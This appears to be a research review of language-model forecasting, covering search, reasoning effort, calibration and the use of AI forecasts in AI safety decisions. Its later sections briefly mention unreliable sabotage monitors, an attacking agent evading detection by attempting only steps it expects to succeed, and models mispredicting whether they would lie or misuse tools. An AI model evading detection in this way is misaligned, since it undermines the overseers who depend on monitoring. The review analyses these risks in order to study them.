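News can change how a model interprets a question. Asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March, a model without news correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that recruits each spring. A search then returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model took MATS to mean the show and answered wrongly. A reader would easily spot this mistake in the model's explanation, but not from its final probability alone.

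The paper's accuracy figures are more trustworthy than its Brier scores. It reports that GPT-4.1, without news, got 88% of the geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. This is impossible if the model's answers and probabilities agree. A forecast on the right side of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, and one on the wrong side has an error of at most 1, so the worst possible score is

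0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The likely cause is the fault in KalshiBench, where the scoring treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes". The examples support this, since one "no" came with a confidence of 0.85, apparently meaning 85% sure of "no", while another came with 0.34, which makes sense only as the probability of "yes". The paper's calibration errors are unreliable for the same reason, so its results can't show whether news made these models more overconfident.

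### How the benefit changes as an event approaches

Search should help more as an event approaches, because more of the answer is already public. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested this with ten models on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model forecast each market at five points between its opening and close, with and without search. The paper measured skill as 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score), so a model that matches the market scores 0 and a better one scores above 0.

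Search improved the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. The average gain was about 0.06 just after a market opened and 1.18 just before it closed. Some of that difference arises because the skill measure divides by the market's Brier score, which is very small near the close, so any change is magnified. Search lowered skill in six of the 50 combinations of model and date. With search, four models beat the market just after opening, but none did near the close, when the price already reflected most of the news.

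As in FABench, the benefit of search depended on the subject. Search helped all ten models on economic statistics but hurt seven of them on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was 0.5% worse than the market's when it forecast from memory, and 48% worse when it used search. Each subject had only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so it would take a larger test to show whether GPT-5.2's decline is typical.

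Claude Opus 4.5 forecast best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more. The model chose how many searches to make, though, and it may have made the most on the hardest questions.

*WorldReasoner* found a similar rise as events approached. Models answered 58.7% of its questions correctly without search, 68.8% with it, and 74.7% when they searched close to the outcome. One reason may be that articles published closer to the event mention the right answer more often. When Sarfati and colleagues tested their eight-billion-parameter forecaster, it got 86% to 94% of questions right if the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% if it didn't. Questions whose answers already appear in the news are probably easier, so these figures overstate how much a mention helps.

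### Whether models change their forecasts by the right amount

An early study suggested that models respond too weakly to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small models on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item. The models forecast before and after seeing the item, and the researchers compared each change with the change in the human crowd's forecast. They concluded that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The direction was also unreliable, since even the best model matched the crowd's in only 35% of cases. When asked directly whether a forecast should rise, fall or stay the same, the best model scored 49%.

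The size of the changes is harder to judge. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't express the researchers' own example of a sensible change, from 60% to 65%. The crowd may also have reacted to information that was not in the news item, and its movement is only a stand-in for the correct change. The study shows more convincingly that the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often when they received all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. With all the news, they also predicted more changes when the crowd had stayed still.

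A newer test with stronger models is more encouraging. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, each on several dates, using an archive of 18.8 million news articles. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the paper uses Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Search and other research tools improved the scores of all 12 models. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 to 0.554, while the market scored 0.498.

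Without tools, the models' forecasts were no better late in an event than early on. With tools, their average score was better late on, at 0.606 for forecasts made in the last third of an event, compared with 0.670 for those made in the first third. Between one forecast and the next, it improved by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when there was little. If each round of reading had merely made the models more confident, their scores would not have improved more when there was more new evidence.

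Finding new evidence also seemed to matter more than the amount of searching. Models that noted more of the new evidence improved more over the course of an event (rank correlation 0.74). Improvement was less strongly correlated with the number of articles they opened (0.49) and the number of searches they made (0.31). Reading more presumably helps when it turns up facts the model didn't already have, which refines FABench's finding about pages read.

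These results probably overstate the value of search for an arbitrary question, because Ye and colleagues kept only events for which another model judged that the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast. Even so, the models' score improved by only 0.064 from the first third of an event to the last, while the market's improved by 0.159. Traders may have known things that were not in the archive, so the way the models read the news may not explain the whole difference.

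## Whether longer reasoning improves forecasts

Unlike a search, longer reasoning gives a model no new facts, so it can help only by making better use of the facts the model already has. KalshiBench could not show whether it does, because it compared different models rather than one model at different reasoning settings. Most rankings have the same problem. On FutureSearch's *BTF-3 Leaderboard*, a backtest of 2,386 questions run between June and August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 at an extra-high reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.135 at a low one. The two models differ in many other ways, so the near-tie doesn't show that reasoning effort is useless. Three tests of real forecasts avoid this problem by varying the reasoning effort of a single model.

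### Replaying three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) simulates the news one day at a time. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions written from Al Jazeera articles, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. All resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The forecaster is an agent, a model that chooses its own searches and other actions. It starts with an archive of about 7.1 million articles to search, and can give up to five possible answers to each question, with a probability for each. When it moves to the next day, that day's articles join the archive, and it receives the outcome and its score for any question that has resolved. It can revise its forecasts on the remaining questions any number of times.

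The score is an extension of the one Chandak and colleagues used in training:

score = 1 − sum of (probability − outcome)²

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out. Certainty in the right answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong answer scores −1, and giving no forecast scores 0.

GPT-5.5 did best of the five models tested, and at its highest reasoning setting its top answer was right on 24.8% of questions. The questions were deliberately hard, because the researchers had removed those that models could answer confidently from old news. The four best models all missed the same 229 of the remaining 330.

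Goel and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 at all five effort settings, from none to extra-high. It was considerably more accurate at high effort than at the lower settings, but extra-high effort did not improve accuracy further. Its score followed much the same pattern, with the largest gain between no reasoning and the next setting. Without reasoning, its score was far below zero, although its accuracy was not nearly as bad.

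A forecaster can score this badly with reasonable answers if its probabilities are too high. Suppose two agents each name one answer per question and are right on 20 of 100 questions. The agent that gives every answer a 90% probability scores −0.45 on average, while the one that gives every answer 20% scores 0.04. Goel and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote, or summaries of it where the developer hides the full text, and found that much of it went into choosing the probability. A model that skips this step can still name a plausible answer, but it has done little to work out how likely that answer is.

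GPT-5.5 also used its tools far more at high effort, so some of the gain probably came from extra searching rather than from thinking alone. Another experiment, with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort throughout, suggests how much accuracy depended on new evidence. When the researchers stopped adding articles after the first day, accuracy at the end of the simulation was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. Without new evidence, the agent still kept revising its forecasts, became more and more confident, and ended with a score below zero. This is one of the language-model forecasting results closest to what Oskamp found in human judges.

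Earlier forecasts can also make an agent's later ones worse. Goel and colleagues started every model from the first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, which were the worst of the group. All of them still had scores below zero at the end, including models that had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. This happened even though the simulation kept reporting their negative scores. The agents' notes caused a similar problem, because models sometimes treated their earlier guesses as established facts. Notes were useful overall, though, since all three models tested without them did worse.

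GPT-5.5 was more accurate than in the full simulation when it forecast each question separately, one day before the answer was due, with no earlier forecast to revise. Its accuracy was 31.2%, but its score was no better because it distributed its probabilities poorly among the possible answers.

### More reasoning about the same news

The simple bots that Metaculus entered in its spring 2026 tournament give a cleaner test of reasoning, because a news service supplies the articles instead of the model searching for them. The bots below answered the same 297 questions with the same prompt and news service. Their scores are relative to Metaculus's other simple bots, with 95% intervals in brackets.

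| Model | Default effort | High effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) | 2.74 |

These scores are logarithmic, so a gain of two or three points is roughly like giving the actual outcome a probability of 80% instead of 78%. Both models did better at high effort, but the intervals overlap heavily. If effort made no difference, both models would still improve together about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence of a benefit.

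Any benefit from a higher reasoning setting may be small partly because the prompt already makes every bot reason a little. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Prompts can matter about as much as reasoning effort. GPT-4.1, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, scored 6.84 with a prompt that Metaculus had optimised, slightly above GPT-5.2 at its default setting.

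### A fixed procedure instead of longer thought

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, argue that most agents reason in the wrong way. The agents collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a number, with no calculation connecting the two. The researchers' system, AuditForecast, makes the model choose a quantitative method first, search for the inputs it needs, and calculate a base probability. For a question about a share price, this is usually a formula based on how much the price tends to move. The model then lists relevant facts that the formula leaves out, merges any that have the same cause, and gives each a multiplier:

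final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

If the base probability is 30%, the odds are 0.43. If one fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another multiplies them by 0.8, the odds become 0.51, a probability of 34%.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort than at medium or high. AuditForecast's performance varied much less with effort. It did better than the ordinary agent at all three settings and made far fewer searches at medium and high. A model with a good procedure seems to need less reasoning to reach a sensible probability, although 90 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

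In the larger test, GPT-5.4's Brier score on Polymarket questions was 0.1225 with AuditForecast and 0.1342 with the ordinary agent. Even the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1270 with AuditForecast. But many of these questions were about stock and cryptocurrency prices, for which good formulas exist. On sports questions, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing, scoring 0.2517 with AuditForecast and 0.2538 without it. There is no good reason to expect AuditForecast to do as well on questions about coups or peace treaties.

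AuditForecast records each step, so Cao and colleagues could also check where GPT-5.4's reasoning went wrong. They had another model compare the multipliers for stock questions with what later happened. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, and that GPT-5.4 overstated a fact's importance much more often than it understated it. One outcome can't prove that a multiplier was too large, and the judging model had been given the outcomes. Still, a general tendency to overstate the importance of facts would explain why an agent that keeps finding reasons could become too confident.

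### Questions that already have answers

Most research on reasoning and confidence uses questions whose answers people already know, so it doesn't test forecasting. A model may have read those answers in training, which is impossible for the result of next month's election. The studies help explain how reasoning affects confidence, but they reach opposite conclusions.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel's scientists label each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to guess the label. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget between 64 and 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model overestimated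 the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. The same thing happened with expert ratings of how likely various substances are to cause cancer.

In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, the model estimated how sure other people were, and longer reasoning made its estimates too high. The model gave no confidence in its own guesses, so despite the title, the study doesn't measure calibration as forecasters use the word. Lacombe and colleagues also found that search raised accuracy to 88.3%, and they concluded that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That may well be true, but the panel prints its confidence labels at the end of its sentences, so the search could have returned the answers.

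Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini how confident they were in their own answers at three levels of reasoning effort. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science problems, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5% between low and high effort. But on short questions about obscure facts, accuracy hardly rose and ECE got worse.

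Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, ECE rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. They conclude that reasoning makes models surer of their mistakes. That matters to anyone who acts on one of those mistakes, but it doesn't prove that calibration got worse overall. If extra reasoning makes a model right more often, its confidence should rise, and it will rise on some of the questions it still gets wrong.

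Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six open reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Greater knowledge doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246). It was also better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

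The count of 33 may be slightly off. The paper's main tables give identical figures on every measure for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, so one set is probably a copying error. The most useful evidence comes from a separate experiment without those models. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models a few examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning and asked them to imitate it. All three became better calibrated on both sets of questions. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

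*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 47 questions designed to provoke common mistakes, with instructions asking for no, light, medium or heavy reasoning. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, respectively. The heaviest reasoning therefore gave the best calibration, contrary to the title's claim that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

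Those figures can't be right either, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, the model was about 95% confident and 46% accurate, so its ECE was at least 0.49. With heavy reasoning, it was 98% confident and 74% accurate, so its ECE was at least 0.24. If the averages are correct, reasoning roughly halved the model's overconfidence, because its accuracy rose much more than its confidence. Even this is weak evidence, since only 42% of all the responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence.

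### Revising the first answer or defending it

To test which part of reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues took the reasoning that one model had written about trivia questions, removed one element at a time and asked the model to answer again. AUC here is the chance that the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one.

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
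| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and changes of direction harmed calibration the most. The model gave slightly more right answers than before, but its ECE was nearly four times as high, about the same as with no reasoning. The remaining text argued only for the final answer and no longer showed the model that another answer might be right. This fits the human experiments that Haran and colleagues review, in which people became less overconfident after arguing against their own answers.

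When Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" at the point where the models would have stopped, calibration did not consistently improve.

Longer reasoning can also lead to more wrong answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without search and told most of them to answer only if they were sure. For most models, extra reasoning brought little or no consistent gain in accuracy. Several gave more wrong answers, largely because they attempted questions they had previously declined. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the share of wrong answers on one test rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new mistakes were on questions the model had declined at low reasoning effort.

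In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a scientist had received an honour. At low effort, it gave no date. At high effort, it guessed "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and then wrote that it was fairly sure. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guess made after the same number of words comes at a smaller percentage of a longer text.

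Hiremath and Hiremath offer a formal version of the idea, which they call hypothesis lock-in. A language model writes each word based on everything before it, so after an early guess, later text is more likely to agree with that guess. If the model then treats this agreement as evidence for the guess, its confidence will rise without any change in accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model never abandons its first guess, but Yoon's results show that models sometimes change direction, and that their confidence is more accurate when they do.

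Having a model's reasoning checked independently may improve calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state how likely the answer was to be right. This generally improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on obscure facts, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. When the request didn't mention flaws, average calibration got slightly worse. Developers would need to test this kind of check on each model before relying on it.

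### Where the extra effort goes

Differences in the kind of question explain some of the conflict between the studies. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning can't help a model recall an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if the fact wasn't in its training, because reasoning adds no information beyond what the model and the question already contain. The same limit may explain why more effort didn't consistently help with the population statistics in Hobor and colleagues' study. In a science problem, by contrast, the model may know every principle it needs and still have to work out the answer.

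Longer reasoning can improve a forecast when a quick answer would leave out relevant information the model has. For example, a model asked whether a central bank will cut its rate may have the inflation figures, the date of the next meeting and a record of how often the bank has surprised people, but a quick answer may use only one of these. Once the model has used them all, further reasoning can't supply information it lacks, such as what the committee members said yesterday.

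The benefit of more reasoning also depends on how much the model was already doing. GPT-5.5 gained most when it went from no reasoning to some, and nothing from the last increase. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning reasoning on can help even where extending it does not. Comparing reasoning with none will therefore tend to show a benefit, while comparing a lot with even more may show none or a loss. Gains may continue to a higher reasoning setting in FutureSim than on factual questions because an agent can use the extra effort to search. When GPT-5.5 had nothing new to find, the extra effort made it more confident.

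This suggests a check that needs no outcomes. A researcher can ask a model for its most likely answers to a few hundred questions, then have it reconsider them using the same articles. If the model assigns those answers an average probability of 60% the first time and 70% the second, at least one average must be wrong, because the same answers can't come true both 60% and 70% of the time. Outcomes would still be needed to tell whether the model was underconfident at first or raised its probabilities without good reason. Metaculus's bots provide the closest thing to a full test of this kind, but their published scores combine calibration and discrimination, so the scores don't show how the extra reasoning affected either one.

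## When AI forecasts can be relied on in safety decisions

A model can forecast as well as experts on average and still be too inaccurate for a particular decision. The relevant safety decisions are whether to release an AI model, when to add safeguards against its misuse, and how to prepare for dangerous abilities that later models may have. Each depends on the chance of some future event, such as criminals using a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a language model will estimate that chance in minutes.

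There are few published examples of anyone acting on an AI forecast in a safety decision, though developers may do so internally without announcing it. In the example Astral Codex Ten gives, Google DeepMind used human superforecasters, not AI, to predict risks from one of its models.

Some proposals would give forecasts a formal role. Trials of whether a model helps people do harmful things can take months, and new models appear faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests fitting a statistical model to past trials and using it to predict the result for a new AI model from its benchmark scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted harm passed a set threshold. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes testing forecasters by showing them a model's results on some tests and asking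 them to predict its results on others.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the loss has a probability p. Skipping the precaution costs p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, in the same units, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 5%. That threshold rises to 10% if the precaution works only half the time, and falls to 1% if the precaution always works but the loss would be 100. Nobody knows the size of the loss from a dangerous model with much precision, so estimates of it deserve as much scrutiny as the probability.

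Suppose a model gives the loss a probability of 2% when the true chance is 8%. The developer skips the precaution and loses 1.6 on average (0.08 × 20), instead of the 1 that the precaution would have cost. The same error adds only (0.08 − 0.02)², or 0.0036, to the expected Brier score. The best models on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year, so making this error on every question would set a model back by less than three months. If the model made it on one question in 20, its average score would rise by 0.00018, which is too little to show in any ranking.

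A much larger error can be harmless. If the model's forecast is 30% and the true chance is 60%, the expected Brier score rises by 0.09, which is 25 times as much, but the developer takes the precaution either way.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide the problem. A model could forecast 2% on half of its questions, where 8% of the events happen, and 8% on the other half, where 2% happen. All these forecasts fall into the lowest of the usual ten bins, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. A developer who acts on risks above 5% would make the wrong decision on every question.

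### How many outcomes would reveal the error

Ten resolved questions are probably too few to reveal that a model forecasts 2% when the true chance is 8%, because there is a 43% chance that none of the ten events happens. Eighty-five questions are enough for a reasonable test, because five or more of the events would happen 82% of the time if the true chance were 8%, but less than 3% of the time if it were 2%.

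That test shows only that 2% is too low. The developer needs to know whether the true chance is above 5%, and testing that equally reliably takes about 500 questions. Both figures assume the events are independent. Forty forecasts about misuse of the same model would provide much less evidence than 40 about unrelated models, because one good safeguard could prevent all the incidents involving that model.

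It also helps to score the decisions that a model's forecasts would have led to. On each past question, the model gets 1 penalty point if its forecast would have led to the precaution, 20 if it would not have and the loss happened, and none otherwise. The model in the example averages 1.6 points per question, compared with 1 for always taking the precaution and 0.08 for a forecaster with perfect foresight. If a model averages more points than always taking the precaution, the developer is better off without it for that decision, whatever its Brier score.

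*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of scores for evaluating estimates of how often a model will produce a specific harmful output, when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It does so because underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditors' time.

Doubt about a low forecast is a reason to raise it. Suppose a model forecasts a 2% chance, but a developer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The developer should then use 6%, which is above the threshold. An official who ignores the forecast as unreliable and one who accepts the 2% both skip the precaution, and by this reasoning both are wrong.

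### How safety questions differ from benchmark questions

| | Typical benchmark question | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Days to months | Months to decades |
| Feedback | The outcome settles the question | A precaution may prevent the outcome, or nobody may detect it |
| Rarity | Common enough to score in hundreds | Rare, and sometimes unprecedented |
| Base rates | Long records of similar events | Few comparable events |
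| Market price | Often available | Usually missing, or based on very few people |

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the ForecastBench questions resolved by early 2026 were mostly short-range and on subjects with plenty of data, while those that look further ahead and require more judgment were still open. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this point, but ten-year forecasts on a two-year-old benchmark can't be scored yet.

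Even short-range forecasts can be hard to check. If a developer adds a safeguard and no attack follows, the forecast of an attack may have been wrong, or the safeguard may have worked. To find out which, the developer would have to leave the safeguard out. The proposal to run human trials only after a high forecast has a related weakness, because a forecast that is wrongly low prevents the trial that would have exposed the error. The proposal therefore needs the spot checks to catch such errors.

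Safety decisions also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious incident if the developer delays a release by three months. Alexander lists these among the open problems in AI forecasting. One difficulty is that developers tend to delay models that worry them, so incidents might be more common after delays even if every delay reduced the risk. A forecast based on this pattern would count against delaying. The user has to ask how the delay itself would change the risk, and no later outcome can fully check the answer.

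One of language models' main strengths in forecasting is grounding forecasts in base rates. No base rate exists for the first AI model with some dangerous ability, so the forecast depends largely on which comparison is chosen.

Market prices are scarce too. One of the few public questions on the subject, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), asks about risk levels for AI that does AI research. It had two forecasters. With so few forecasters, a model has little to copy, but its own forecast may also add the most, since Tiwari and colleagues found larger improvements in small crowds and little-traded markets.

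### Distant and unlikely events

Some evidence suggests that models handle low probabilities better than high ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, and badly overconfident on events they thought likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts stayed close to the observed frequencies up to about 70%. This is encouraging but too coarse for a 5% threshold, because a model can be well calibrated on average below 10% and still confuse 2% with 8%. The models tested are also more than a year old.

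For quantities that grow, a yes-or-no test can mislead people about which model to use. In the strategy game of Merrill and colleagues, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of a range, and this was not because the questions differed. For quantities that often collapse, such as an empire's treasury, the researchers turned each range into a probability of passing one ordinary cut-off. When the same forecasts were scored that way, the more capable models did better (correlation 0.50, against −0.50 for the whole range). An ordinary cut-off misses errors at the high end of the range, and the high end matters most to someone planning hospital beds.

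Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole range, or testing several cut-offs near the top. They found no such problem in influenza, so it doesn't affect everything that grows. For measles, telling models only that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the problem at 20 weeks. The capable models tended to overestimate growth, so a government that relied on them to predict a growing number of AI incidents might prepare for too many.

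Forecasts on some safety questions can't be scored. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in a 2023 survey, their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

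The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating their training data, which may include the survey, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models also shared errors on ordinary questions, which is another reason not to treat the 241 models' estimates as independent. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but did not give higher or lower estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical estimate of 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive.

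Kauk also varied the amount of reasoning. The models' best estimates hardly changed, but the top of their 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the highest setting than at the medium setting. On this question, longer reasoning made the models express more uncertainty. Without an outcome, we can't tell whether the wider range is better.

Two AI forecasts can be close and still lead to opposite decisions. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Someone willing to fund work on the treaty only if its chance was above 2% would fund it based on Preseen's forecast but not on FutureSearch's.

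### What models predict about themselves and each other

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know what it can do and how it will behave. Asking a language model to predict test results would be much cheaper than running every test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had models predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. Exact scores were hard to predict, but the forecasts helped identify which tests would be harder.

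Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked what share of a benchmark the system would answer correctly. On 400 cases from benchmarks they had not used in development, the typical error was 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. The estimate was about as informative as eight of the system's own graded answers. On an earlier set, it was about as informative as four, with a 90% interval from zero to ten.

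Most of this skill came from recognising the system's name. Given two systems, Claude picked the higher scorer 82.0% of the time with a full description and 81.7% with the name alone. On benchmarks released after its training cutoff, Claude did only two points better than always picking the newer system, a difference that chance could explain. It was also much better at predicting differences between systems than differences between questions. A developer deciding on a release has a new system, often has new tests, and wants to know which dangerous tasks the system can do. The forecasts help least in these conditions, and the developer would probably learn more from a dozen graded answers.

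Models generally overestimate their own abilities, so asking the model itself may not give a better forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

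In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, so a contract was worth taking if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but hardly changed its estimates, and it made almost nothing.

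Barkan and colleagues also asked models for a new estimate after every step of longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as the tasks went on, much as Oskamp's judges did as they read each new part of the file.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested how well models predict their own success on command-line tasks, and all of them overestimated it, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 to 41 for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the models' predictions were lower, but they fell by less than the success rates did.

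The danger of such overconfidence depends on the question. A developer may add an unnecessary safeguard if a model overstates its ability to help with a cyberattack, but may rely on a monitor that doesn't work if the model overstates its ability to spot another model's sabotage. Better self-knowledge also has risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid detection by attempting only the steps it expects to succeed.

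Models' predictions of their own behaviour are weaker still. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, then measured what they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Larger models showed no detectable difference. A model's description of how it will behave therefore deserves no more weight than a general guess about AI systems.

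### How people use an AI forecast

People make these decisions, so the decisions depend on how likely people think an event is after reading the forecast. Several experiments suggest that people readily trust AI advice until they see it fail. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people followed a model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. When they found out the right answers, they learned to match their reliance to the model's reliability. Without that feedback, models still changed people's minds in 89% of final trials when people had been unsure and in 44% when people had been confident.

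Showing people a model's confidence can make them more overconfident without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing a model's. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points among people who saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw its confidence. Showing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model's stated confidence was only 80% to 90%, its answers made people more confident but not more accurate.

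People can learn to correct for an overconfident model, given enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers to a visual task were right, using only its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. But they had 50 trials and learned the outcome immediately after each, while a safety official might wait years for 50 forecasts to resolve.

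An overconfident AI assistant can still improve people's forecasts. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people one of three AI assistants for six forecasting questions. The first had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, the second had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and the third was a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The first two made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the third did. One question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, compared with the third.

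How people use a model may matter more than which model they use. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people with and without AI help in a pilot with Polymarket questions.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
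| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| Average of four models alone | 4 | 0.055 |

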